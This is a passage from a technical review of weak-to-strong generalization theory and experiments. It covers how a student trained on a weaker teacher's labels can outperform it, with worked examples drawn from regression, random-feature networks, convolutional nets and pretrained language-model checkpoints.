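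Here the strength of each direction decreases as a power of its rank, and so does the size of the target along it. A network effectively fits only on the order of n^z directions, where z depends on the number of training examples, the width and the ridge penalty. Fitting more directions captures more of the target but also more of the noise.

For example, suppose the j-th strongest direction has strength j^(−2), and the target's mean square along it is j^(−3). If both networks are extremely wide, the teacher's error from failing to fit the target is on the order of n^(−2z), and its error from noise is on the order of n^(−(1−z)). Their sum is smallest at about z = 1/3, where both are on the order of n^(−2/3). The table compares three teachers with a student that fits about n^(1/3) directions and trains on at least n weak labels.

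| Directions the teacher fits | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/3) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−2/3) |
| n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) |
| n | does not fall | n^(−2/3) |

If n rises from 1,000 to a million, the student's error falls to about a hundredth of its earlier value in every row. The teacher in the last row has too small a penalty and fits as many directions as it has labels, so noise keeps its error from falling at all. Its student's error still falls at the best rate that any method can guarantee for such targets.

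Wu and colleagues prove that a student can improve the scaling law only if it fits fewer directions than its teacher. Similarly, the infinitely wide student with early stopping can represent more functions than its teacher but learns only the strongest directions before it stops. If the ridge student has unlimited weak labels, its penalty no longer matters and only its width can restrict it, so it must be narrower than its teacher to improve the scaling law. Zeinalpour and Najafi find that limiting the number of weak labels or student units can filter errors in this way without a penalty or early stopping.

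When noise dominates the teacher's error, the student can always improve the scaling law with a suitable width and penalty. If the error comes mainly from the teacher missing part of the target, the student can improve the scaling law only if it is wider than the teacher and the target is concentrated enough in the strong directions. This second kind of improvement can occur even when the teacher's training labels contain no noise, as in the work of Medvedev and colleagues.

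If the teacher's width and penalty are the best possible, no student improves its scaling law, because the best exponent is the same for a student trained on weak labels as for a teacher trained on correct ones. In this model, training on weak labels therefore improves the scaling law only by making up for a teacher that is badly tuned or too narrow. Wu and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simulations with 20,000 input dimensions.

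## Gains from regularization, limited data and network architecture

If a teacher has fitted some of the noise in its training labels, a student can outperform it just by fitting its own labels less closely. Wu and colleagues found such gains in random-feature networks, but only when the teacher was badly tuned or too narrow. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) first studies the effect in linear regression, where both models have the same features. In a second setting, the student has a penalty that suits the target better, and in a third it has hard-to-learn features from pretraining.

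### Making up for a teacher's weak penalty

In the first model, the inputs have d Gaussian coordinates with variance 1. The target is a linear function with a mean square of 1 and no preferred direction. The teacher and student both use ridge regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. The teacher trains on n labels with noise of variance σ², and the student trains on the teacher's labels for new inputs.

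The teacher's best penalty λ is σ²d/n. Moniri and Hassani prove that no student can outperform a teacher whose penalty is at least this large. If the teacher's penalty is smaller and the student has more weak labels than coordinates, the student outperforms the teacher when its own penalty is positive and sufficiently small.

The reason is easiest to see with unlimited weak labels. The student's weights are then the teacher's weights divided by 1 + λ, so training only shrinks the teacher's output. This helps because label noise makes the weights of an unpenalized teacher too large on average. If such a teacher has an error of E, the best shrinkage reduces it to E/(1 + E). For example, with 500 coordinates, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, the teacher's error is 0.33 and the best student's is 0.25. But the best penalty would have reduced the teacher's own error to 0.24 without any student.

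Here the student needs only the target's size relative to the noise, and the gain is correspondingly limited. If an unpenalized teacher is better than always predicting zero, its student removes less than half of the teacher's error.

When there are fewer weak labels than coordinates, the student loses part of the teacher's signal, so it is harder for the student to outperform the teacher. The student's regularization penalty must then lie between two limits, and for some teachers no penalty lets the student outperform them. With 416 weak labels and 500 coordinates, the formula for the student's error implies that the student can outperform an unpenalized teacher only if that teacher's error exceeds about 0.54.

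### A penalty that suits the target

In the second model, the student's penalty is much weaker along one chosen direction than along the others. Moniri and Hassani prove that, compared with an ordinary penalty of the same strength, this penalty lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to ζ², where ζ is the correlation between the chosen direction and the target's direction. The student can then outperform even a teacher with the best ordinary penalty.

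The table shows the effect for the teacher with an error of 0.24, given unlimited weak labels and the best penalty strength for each student. The first four correlations are the ones Moniri and Hassani used in their simulations.

| Correlation ζ | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 |
| 0.68 | 0.222 |
| 0.89 | 0.168 |
| 0.98 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.056 |

With a perfect correlation, the student keeps only the component of the teacher's output along the target. The student's error is then the square of the teacher's, as in the random-feature networks. The gain is small when the correlation is 0.68.

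Moniri and Hassani suggest that either pretraining or a suitable architecture could produce such a penalty, and the proof works with both. However, the right direction is hard to find. A direction chosen at random would provide almost none of the benefit, as with the random concepts and subspaces discussed earlier, and choosing one by hand requires knowledge that isn't in the weak labels.

### Easy features from the teacher and hard ones from pretraining

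Only the third model requires pretraining. Its target is the sum of an easy part and a hard part, each of which depends on one direction of the input. Let z be the input's value along that direction. A part is easy if its average product with z is nonzero, as for the function z itself, and hard if that average is zero, as for z² − 1.

Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to that language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks.

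Both models are two-layer networks, and each takes one gradient step on its first layer. The teacher starts with random weights, so its step depends mainly on the average product of the labels and the inputs. That average points only along the easy direction, so the teacher doesn't learn the hard one. The student's initial weights have an added component along the hard direction, which represents pretraining. After one step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights align with both directions.

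The theorem concerns these directions and does not prove that the student's error is lower than the teacher's. Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the weak labels could make the student lose the hard direction. On a hard task the gain could be large, since the student has a component of the target that the teacher lacks. But pretraining has to supply that component, because the weak labels contain almost no information about it.

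### Identical models and a limited number of weak labels

Zeinalpour and Najafi also remove the difference in penalties between teacher and student. Both models are linear functions of the same p coordinates, and both train without a penalty until they fit their labels exactly. If several sets of weights fit, training yields the set with the smallest sum of squares. The teacher trains on n noisy labels, where n is less than p, and the student trains on m weak labels.

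The student's weights are then a projection of the teacher's weights onto the space spanned by the student's m inputs. Any part of the teacher's weights perpendicular to all those inputs has no effect on the weak labels, so the student sets it to zero. Once m reaches p, the inputs span the whole space and the student copies the teacher exactly. The student can therefore outperform the teacher only when it has fewer weak labels than coordinates.

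Suppose there are two coordinates, the first equal to 3 or −3 and the second to 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The target is the first coordinate, so the correct weights are (1, 0). The teacher has learned (1, 2), which gives it a squared error of 4, and the student receives one weak label.

| Student's input | Teacher's label | Student's weights | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
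| (3, 1) | 5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.50 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | (0.3, −0.1) | 4.42 |

The other two inputs only reverse the signs, so the student's average error is 3.46, lower than the teacher's. If the teacher's second weight were 0.5 instead of 2, the teacher's error would be 0.25 and the student's average error would be 0.385. The projection shrinks the wrong weight but also distorts the correct one, so it helps only if the teacher's error is large enough.

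In general, the student keeps a larger share of the teacher's weights along coordinates with more variance, because those coordinates dominate the inputs. The average shares add up to m. If all coordinates had the same variance, each average share would be m/p, and the student would on average do worse than any teacher that beats the zero answer, as in the earlier calculation with random features. The projection can favour the target over the teacher's errors only if the coordinates differ in variance.

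### How many weak labels give a gain

Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the i-th coordinate has variance i^(−α), a power law with α between 1 and about 2.41. The target's weights have the same average size for every coordinate. Most of the target's variation therefore comes from the first few coordinates, whereas the noise in the teacher's labels affects many more. The power-law assumption takes the place of pretrained knowledge.

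Their results apply in the limit where the number of coordinates and the number of the teacher's labels grow large in proportion to each other. If α is at most 2 and there is any label noise, the student gains whenever m is a fixed fraction of p, however small, but if α is above 2, that fraction must exceed a critical value for the student to gain.

The results differ if m stays fixed while p grows. For α between 1 and 2 and low noise, the student needs about

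m ≈ (C/σ²)^(1/(α − 1))

weak labels, where C depends on α and on the ratio of the teacher's labels to coordinates. At α = 1.8, halving the noise variance multiplies this number by about 2.4. For α above 2 and low noise, no fixed number is enough. These fixed-number results also assume that the formulas remain valid outside the setting for which earlier work proved them.

The researchers tested the formulas in simulations with 400 coordinates, 200 labels for the teacher and 1,000 trials per setting. The last column of the table comes from these simulations, and the two columns of errors are calculated from the theory.

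| α | Noise variance | Teacher's error | Error of answering zero | Weak labels that give a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 18 to nearly 400 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1 to nearly 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 39 to nearly 400 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 1 or 2, and 30 to nearly 400 |

The predicted thresholds were within five labels of the simulated ones. But in both high-noise settings, the teacher is much worse than a model that always answers zero. This helps explain why one or two weak labels can be enough for the student to outperform the teacher there. A student trained on so few labels has small weights and gives answers close to zero.

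The settings with lower noise are more informative, but the gain still comes entirely from removing label noise, because the part of the gain formula that doesn't depend on noise is always negative. If the teacher's labels were perfect, a student with fewer weak labels than coordinates would do worse than its teacher.

The gain is also limited under these formulas. In the limit of many coordinates, all of the teacher's error comes from label noise. If α is below 2 and the student has many weak labels, but still far fewer than coordinates, the student removes a fraction 2 − α of that error, or 20 per cent at α = 1.8. If α = 2 and the teacher has half as many labels as coordinates, the best choice of m removes about a fifth. An untrained student with no advantage over its teacher achieves these improvements, but they do not resemble mastering something the teacher cannot do.

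### A wider student

Zeinalpour and Najafi's second setting uses the linear random-feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues. The target depends only on k strong coordinates, and the teacher errs only because it has too few features. The student now trains on a limited number of weak labels, without early stopping or a penalty.

Whether the student outperforms its teacher depends on both the number of weak labels and the student's width. Both must exceed k for the student to recover the target. The smaller of the two determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out, and it must lie in a middle range. The larger must be large enough to keep the estimation error low. The student must also have more features than its teacher.

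In one example, the target depends on 20 of 400 coordinates, the teacher has 16 features and the student has 320. The theory predicts that the student will outperform the teacher with 45 to 143 weak labels and again with more than about 650. Between these ranges, the student does worse than the teacher. Its error peaks at 320 labels, the same as its number of features, where fitting the labels requires very large weights. The simulations matched the formulas closely except near this peak.

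The student in this setting can remove errors that don't come from label noise, namely the weight that the teacher wrongly puts on the weak coordinates. But it cannot restore the part of the target that the teacher missed. The teacher's 16 features can capture on average only about four fifths of a target spread over 20 strong coordinates. Since those coordinates all have the same variance, nothing in the student's training favours the missing part.

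### Evidence from distilled language models

Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of distillation as evidence that too many weak labels can remove the gain in practice. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities, which in this study were for the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary web text.

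Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough training, students larger than their teachers could predict text better than the teachers did, at least for teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters. But as the training data increased from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, the advantage eventually disappeared and the student's loss rose back to its teacher's. Burns and colleagues had already pointed out that a student that can compute its teacher's function should copy it once it has enough data. Busbridge and colleagues give the same explanation, but add that it does not account for the student's earlier advantage.

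The study supports the upper limit on the number of weak labels, but it provides little evidence about the projection mechanism, because its students were larger than their teachers and the theory's most distinctive result concerns identical models. Medvedev and colleagues' wide random-feature students, which used no such projection, also fell back to their teachers' level after too much training.

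The result matters more for the question of pretraining, because these students had none and their training loss compared their predictions only with the teacher's, never with the actual next token. A language model can therefore outperform a weaker teacher without first learning from broad data in the usual way. However, the teacher's outputs covered broad text and gave a probability for every possible next token, which is far more information than a yes-or-no label on a narrow task.

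### Convolutional students that learn their own features

*From Linear to Nonlinear* studies a student that starts from small random weights and has to learn its features from the weak supervisor's labels. Both models are convolutional networks, which apply the same filters (sets of weights) to every patch of an input and add up the results.

Each input has three patches. Two contain signals that depend on the correct label, and the third contains random noise. Each class has an easy signal, which is a fixed vector, and a hard signal, which is a fixed vector multiplied at random by +1 or −1. An input can contain two easy signals, two hard signals, or one of each.

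The teacher is linear, so a hard signal and its negative change the teacher's output by equal amounts in opposite directions. On inputs with only hard signals, the teacher is right exactly half the time, however long it trains. The student passes each filter's output through a ReLU, so one filter can respond to the hard signal and another to its negative. Two filters for each class are enough for perfect accuracy.

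The teacher correctly labels inputs that contain both easy and hard signals, and the student learns the hard signals from these inputs, as in Shin and colleagues' account. The teacher labels inputs with only hard signals correctly about half the time, so the effects of the right and wrong labels initially cancel.

### Too few weak labels, enough, and too many

When data are scarce, the student fits every weak label, largely by memorizing the noise patches. Whether this is harmful depends on the quantity

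n p² ν⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p is the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, ν is the length of the hard signal, and σ² is the noise variance in each of a patch's d dimensions. If this quantity is above a certain constant, the student's error is close to zero, although it has fitted all the wrong labels. If the quantity is below another constant, the student is wrong on at least 12 per cent of the inputs with only hard signals. The teacher is wrong on half of them, so this second result does not rule out a gain.

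When data are abundant, the student instead learns both kinds of signal before it memorizes much noise. The theorem shows that if training stops at a suitable time, the student predicts the correct label for every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled, and has almost no error on new inputs.

Further training can undo this. Suppose 300 of 1,000 training inputs contain both kinds of signal and another 300 contain only hard signals, with two hard patches each. The teacher's correct labels then cover 600 hard patches and its wrong labels cover 300. At the start, every example has the same influence on training, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

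Later in training, an example's influence depends on how much probability the student gives to the opposite of its weak label. If the student is 95 per cent confident in the correct answer for inputs with both signals, and 80 per cent confident for inputs with only hard signals, the correct labels have a total influence of 300 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.2 = 75. The wrong labels have an influence of 300 × 0.8 = 240, so training begins to reverse what the student has learned about the hard signals.

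This explanation of the harm is informal and has not been proved, but simulations showed the same pattern. The teacher trained on 5,000 correct labels and reached 85.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 85 per cent expected when 30 per cent of inputs have only hard signals.

| Weak labels | Value of the quantity above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Fits all weak labels, with test accuracy close to the teacher's |
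| 2,000 | 14 | Ends with higher test accuracy than the teacher |
| 20,000 | 135 | Nearly perfect test accuracy early on, then a decline |

The researchers also tried a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They joined pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, and the task was to tell whether a pair was even or odd. They made the digits from 4 to 9 very faint to serve as hard signals and surrounded every digit with noise. The teacher was a small network trained on 500 correct labels, and the student was a convolutional network. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five runs, with the student's standard deviation in brackets.

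| Weak labels | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 (4.0) |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 (1.3) |
| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 (2.9) |
| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 (2.7) |
| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 (1.2) |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The student never gains more than about 2.5 percentage points, far less than on the artificial data.

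### How hard the hard signal is

More correct labels would not help the linear teacher with the hard signals, yet a student that starts untrained can eliminate nearly all of the resulting error. The artificial student's gain therefore comes from more than removing estimation noise. Of the explanations that need no pretraining, this one comes closest to describing a student that learns something its teacher cannot represent.

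The structure of the signals takes the place of pretraining. Each hard signal is a fixed vector that recurs throughout the data, and the student's filters can detect it in any patch. The theorem also requires inputs with both kinds of signal to be several times as common as inputs with only hard ones, although the simulations succeeded when the two were equally common.

The hard signal is also hard mainly for the linear teacher. A ReLU network can learn it from random weights by ordinary gradient descent if enough of the labels are correct. The theorem does not cover targets that an untrained network would struggle to learn even with correct labels. In Moniri and Hassani's third model, pretraining handles this kind of difficulty.

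## Concepts an untrained student cannot learn, and tests across pretraining

Some targets are so hard that an untrained network makes almost no progress on them with a moderate number of examples, even if every label is correct. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Yao and colleagues, uses such targets to argue for pretraining. It combines a theorem about a very simple network with tests on hundreds of checkpoints, the copies of a language model that its developers save during pretraining.

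### A target with one hidden direction

The target is a single-index model, which means that it depends on the input x only through one direction θ:

f(x) = h(θ·x)

Here θ is a unit vector in d dimensions, and h is a fixed function of one variable. The teacher and student both use h, but each has its own unit weight vector, θ_T for the teacher and w for the student. The student therefore only has to find the right direction, and it can represent both the target and the teacher exactly.

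The inputs are Gaussian, with variance 1 + λ along one direction, v, and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to v. The direction v represents the dominant concept in the pretraining data and may or may not be close to θ.

The student trains on αd examples, where α stays fixed as d grows. It sees each example once, takes a small gradient step on it and then rescales its weights to length 1.

### Why a random start fails

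The correlation between two vectors of length 1 is their inner product. A random vector's squared correlations with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The student's initial correlation with θ is therefore typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

How much this matters depends on h, which can be written as a weighted sum of a constant and the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) explains that the information exponent is the lowest nonzero degree that appears in this sum. Yao and colleagues assume an exponent of at least 3, so the target has no linear or quadratic component. They regard such targets as a model of sophisticated skills like complex reasoning.

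If h(z) = z³ − 3z and the inputs have variance 1, two neurons whose weights have correlation m have outputs with correlation m³. In 10,000 dimensions, the random student's outputs have a correlation of about one in a million with the correct ones. The pull towards the target is proportional to m², which is also tiny. Over all of training, this pull changes m by an amount of order 1/d, while the randomness of individual examples changes it by an amount of order 1/√d, so the student drifts without getting closer to θ.

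Yao and colleagues state in a lemma that if the student starts in a random direction and trains on correct labels, training leaves its expected squared distance from θ unchanged, apart from a difference that vanishes as d grows. They adapt the result from *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025), which shows that training from a random start fails with fewer than about d² examples, or 100 million examples in 10,000 dimensions.

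The teacher's correlation with θ is assumed not to shrink as d grows, so the teacher outperforms the untrained student even when the student has correct labels. In the terms of the original experiment, the ceiling is below the teacher's performance, so there is no performance gap to recover.

Such a teacher may still be inaccurate. With h(z) = z³ − 3z and a correlation of 0.5, its mean squared error is 10.5, compared with 12 for a random student and 6 for always predicting zero.

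### More examples, or the same examples twice

The lemma concerns hard targets and a particular training method, since the student fails even with correct labels. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) shows that plain gradient descent on fresh examples needs roughly d^(k−1) steps for a target with an information exponent k of 2 or more. Other training methods need far fewer examples. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) explains that reusing examples or changing the loss can remove the dependence on the information exponent.

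*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial single-index target from about d examples if it uses each batch twice. The second use has the same effect as transforming the labels, which is also how Awano and Suzuki's algorithm sped up the start of training. The function Yao and colleagues use in their main simulations, z³ − 3z, can be learned in a few steps on a batch of about d examples, according to *Repetita Iuvant* (2024). Reusing examples is common in practice. For instance, Burns and colleagues trained their students on the language tasks for two passes through the data.

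However, learning faster would not by itself let the student beat its teacher in this model. The weak labels are exactly h(θ_T·x), so a student that learns well from them ends up at θ_T and copies the teacher. To do better, it needs other information about θ, which only pretraining provides in this model. This would be true even if the untrained student could learn hard targets easily.

### Principal component analysis as pretraining

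Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis (PCA) of unlabelled inputs. The student starts from the direction of greatest variance instead of a random one. PCA cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite, so the student uses whichever of the two fits the weak labels better.

For example, suppose the variance along v is twice that in the other directions, so λ = 1, and there are nine unlabelled inputs per dimension. In high dimensions, the direction the analysis finds has a correlation of about 0.89 with v. If v's correlation with θ is 0.8, the student starts with a correlation of about 0.72 with the target, however large d is. With fewer than one input per dimension, the analysis would find nothing useful.

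The theorem assumes that v is close to θ, but the unlabelled inputs contain no information about whether it is. The target must therefore be hard to learn from labels but easy to find as a major source of variation in the inputs. Yao and colleagues cite evidence that variation in language models' representations is concentrated in a few directions, and that these models often represent concepts as directions. They acknowledge that principal component analysis may not capture everything that happens in a large model's pretraining.

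The theorem also draws the pretraining inputs from the same distribution as the inputs for weak training, so the same starting direction could come from the task's own unlabelled inputs, without any broader data. A training rule could also use the information in those inputs. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) studies inputs with one high-variance direction and finds that adjusting each gradient step for the inputs' covariance can reduce the number of examples needed from slightly more than d³ to slightly more than d.

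Conversely, high variance along the target direction does not always make training from a random start practical. Jones-McCormick and colleagues identify cases where v and θ are the same direction but a randomly initialized student needs exponentially more examples than a pretrained one.

### The region around the truth

The next result describes what happens once the student is close enough to the target. Let D be the distance between w and θ. Within a certain region around θ, a gradient step on the weak labels has an average pull towards θ of at least

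μD² − φD

The constant μ measures how steeply the error on correct labels curves upwards around θ. The constant φ limits how much the teacher's mistakes can change the average gradient. The pull is guaranteed to be positive when D is greater than φ/μ. At smaller distances, the teacher's mistakes may outweigh the pull.

The proof first shows that the error curves upwards in every direction at θ. Because h has bounded derivatives, the curvature cannot change abruptly, so it stays at least half as large within some distance of θ. Mistakes in the weak labels reduce the pull towards θ by at most φD.

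This region does not shrink as d grows, whereas a random start's correlation with θ does. But the region guaranteed by the proof is very small. For three functions, Yao and colleagues calculate that it extends 6.1, 2.7 and 0.6 degrees around θ. Only the third function, a modified tanh, has an information exponent of 3. The other two are variants of ReLU that still have a linear or quadratic trend.

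Theorem 3.5 follows the student through T steps of size δ/d. Let R be the squared radius of the region. If the student starts inside it and the other conditions hold, then

expected D² ≤ qR + (1 − q)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here q = (1 − δμ/d)^T, which falls from 1 towards 0 during training, and G limits the size of individual gradients. The bound therefore starts at the edge of the region and moves towards a floor. The first part of the floor comes from the randomness of single examples, and smaller steps reduce it. The second part comes from the teacher's mistakes.

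The constants are too conservative to predict real training. For the modified tanh, the conditions require millions of unlabelled inputs per dimension to place the student inside the region. Reducing q to 37 per cent would then take more than 300 million weak labels per dimension. Yao and colleagues say they aimed to prove that a region of fixed size exists, not to give practical figures.

### Whether the theorem proves a gain

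The student minimizes its error on the weak labels by copying the teacher, so the average gradient is exactly zero at θ_T. If the teacher lies inside the region, the lower limit on the pull must hold there too. With D_T as the teacher's distance from θ, this means

0 ≥ μD_T² − φD_T

so D_T is at most φ/μ. The teacher's squared distance is therefore at most φ²/μ², while the bound on the student's squared distance never falls below 2φ²/μ². The theorem always allows the student to be further from the truth than its teacher.

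Suppose the region has a radius of 0.1, or about 5.7 degrees, and φ/μ has the largest value the theorem permits, 0.05. Then the bound on the student's squared distance falls from 0.01 to slightly above 0.005 during training. Any teacher inside the region has a squared distance of at most 0.0025.

If the teacher lies outside the region, the student ends up closer to the truth than the teacher, but it was already closer before it saw any weak labels. In that case, the theorem shows that weak training does not destroy an advantage from pretraining. The theorem does not prove in either case that a student that starts behind its teacher will overtake it.

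### Combining two sources of information

However, a student in this model can overtake its teacher for a simpler reason. The average gradient on the weak labels is a combination of only three vectors, w, θ_T and v, so a student that starts at v moves along the arc from v to θ_T, apart from random fluctuations. If the errors of v and θ_T are unrelated, some points on the arc are closer to θ than either end, just as the average of two independent measurements can be more accurate than either one.

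The table shows how close the student can get to θ on this arc if the teacher's correlation with θ is 0.5 and the two errors are perpendicular. The teacher's distance from θ is then 1.

| Correlation of v with θ | Distance at the start | Smallest distance on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

In the first row, pretraining has provided so little information about θ that the student can gain almost nothing. In the second row, the student starts further from the truth than its teacher, but gets closer to the truth than the teacher during training. If training continues, the student ends up matching the teacher, so training has to stop early.

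Simulations by Yao and colleagues, which used 200 dimensions and a teacher with a correlation of 0.5, agree with this. Over 2,000 steps, a student that started at a correlation of 0.1 never beat the teacher. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 quickly improved and later slid back towards the teacher's level, but they were closer to the truth than the teacher from the start. A separate test of learning rates is better evidence of a real gain, because a student that started at 0.4, further from the truth than its teacher, ended up closer than the teacher with a suitable learning rate.

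However, these simulations do not test the theorem's hard targets. The function z³ − 3z has an information exponent of 3 only if θ·x has variance 1. The simulations use λ = 15, so when the correlation between v and θ is 0.5, the variance is 4.75 and the function has a strong linear trend.

They also report that the region extends to about 50 degrees in practice. That figure is the angle at which they placed the student in a simulation, by setting the correlation between v and θ to 0.65 (49.5 degrees), so it doesn't measure where the region ends. The simulation's target was 2 tanh³(z), which always increases with z and so also has a linear trend.

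### Students from hundreds of checkpoints

The second half of the paper tests how gains develop as real language models are pretrained. The students came from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, two openly released models with about seven billion parameters each. Their teachers were smaller models, such as the one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and OLMo.

The task was reward modelling, again with one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For each dataset, the researchers used 4,000 examples for training models on correct labels, 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing. They froze each checkpoint's features, trained a linear head on them for one pass through the weak labels, and repeated this with five random seeds.

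The pattern was similar for both models and both datasets. Students from the earliest checkpoints did worse than their teacher. At later checkpoints, accuracy rose above the teacher's level and eventually fluctuated without further improvement. For Pythia, students from roughly the first 15 checkpoints did worse than the teacher. These checkpoints span only about the first 3 per cent of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the beginning.

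This is direct evidence that pretraining produces the features these students need. The same architecture, teacher and weak labels gave a loss in performance with early features and a gain with later ones. Yao and colleagues call the change a phase transition and match it to the two cases of their theory, with early checkpoints outside the region and later ones inside it.

They also measured how well a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on correct labels, predicted the answers from each checkpoint's last layer. The table compares how much of the variation in the students' accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints is explained by the probe's performance and by the model's ordinary evaluation loss.

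| Student and dataset | Explained by probe accuracy | Explained by evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 66% | 37% |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 90% | 26% |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 44% | 45% |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 56% | 35% |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases. Yao and colleagues suggest that developers might use probes to estimate whether weak supervision will work before doing a full training run. But the probe and the student are both linear classifiers on the same checkpoint's features and differ only in their training labels, so the probe's accuracy is close to the highest the student could reach. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that students do better when the features make the task easier to learn from either kind of label. Both quantities also rise during early pretraining, which would produce some correlation anyway.

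Yao and colleagues attribute the late fluctuations to noise in the weak labels. But the probes were trained on correct labels, and their performance also rose and then fluctuated, so changes in the features themselves are a more likely cause. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a similar result in a different setting. When both were trained further on mathematics, a checkpoint taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining generalized better than the final checkpoint, even though continued pretraining had improved performance on data like that used in the mathematics training.

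### What freezing the features rules out

A student with frozen features cannot learn new ones from the weak labels. The first Pythia checkpoint is an untrained network, so the student built on it is a linear head on random features, much like the students of Medvedev and colleagues. This student's failure shows that a transformer's random features do not suit this task, but an untrained network might perform differently if all its weights were trained, as in the convolutional networks that learned hard signals from weak labels.

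In the lemma, the student fails because gradient descent cannot find the right direction from a random start. Freezing the features also removes this obstacle, because training a linear head is a convex problem. The early checkpoints must therefore fail for another reason, most likely because their features do not contain the answer in a form that a linear head can use. The checkpoint study supports the importance of pretrained features, but it does not test the theorem's explanation.

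For pretrained models, training only a linear head on frozen features is a reasonable guide to how they learn from a weak supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues repeated their language experiments this way and found the same general trends as with full fine-tuning, although fine-tuning gave better results.

But they also found that fine-tuning on weak labels can improve the features. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached an average accuracy of 72 per cent, and full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels first and then training a probe on correct ones gave 78 per cent, which closed 60 per cent of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the features. The final probe still needed correct labels, so this method cannot train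 a student from weak labels alone.

### Had the students seen the tasks before?

Pretraining may help by giving a model general features or by showing it the answers. Burns and colleagues call the second possibility pretraining leakage. Their models' pretraining data probably included science questions similar to the test questions, along with people's answers. For chess, the data included games by players rated at least 1800, although the puzzles required the best move rather than the move someone had played.

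Other results suggest that some of this knowledge was easy to bring out. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. On the chess puzzles, some strong students trained by very weak teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues warn that leakage could make their results too optimistic. A future model might acquire superhuman abilities without ever seeing a person demonstrate them, and such abilities may be harder to bring out with weak labels.

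They tested this concern with images. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier. The students were linear heads on features from DINO, a method that trains on images without labels. The researchers trained the heads on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and tested them on another 10,000.

| Features | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
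|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

DINO was pretrained without classification labels, so the gains cannot come from memorized answers. Pretraining on unlabelled data was enough, as Yao and colleagues assume when they represent pretraining by principal component analysis. The experiment had no student with untrained features, so it does not show that pretraining was necessary.

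### Making the task more salient

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak supervision works best when the task is salient to the student, meaning that the student already represents it prominently. They tried to increase salience in reward modelling, where plain training had recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. Before weak training, they fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the reward data, without labels showing which replies people preferred.

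This extra step raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had also received it. When the researchers also stopped training at the best point, which they needed correct labels to identify, the student recovered about 30 to 40 per cent of the gap. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have contained hints about what a good reply looks like.

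The student had the same architecture and general pretraining in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of extra training on relevant unlabelled text, which made the weak labels more effective. The checkpoint study varies the amount of general pretraining instead, and its results also suggest that more pretraining makes weak labels more effective.

A pretrained student can still fail if the teacher's answers are as salient as the task. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question stating the teacher's answer. The student kept its pretrained knowledge, but copying the answer from the prompt became the easiest way to fit the labels. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

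The same thing happened with linear heads on features from a model in the GPT-4 family. Burns and colleagues built teachers that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly. The students were only slightly more accurate than their teachers. When the researchers instead trained students with the same features on correct labels, flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's, the students were much more accurate than the labels.

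### The reply to theories without pretraining

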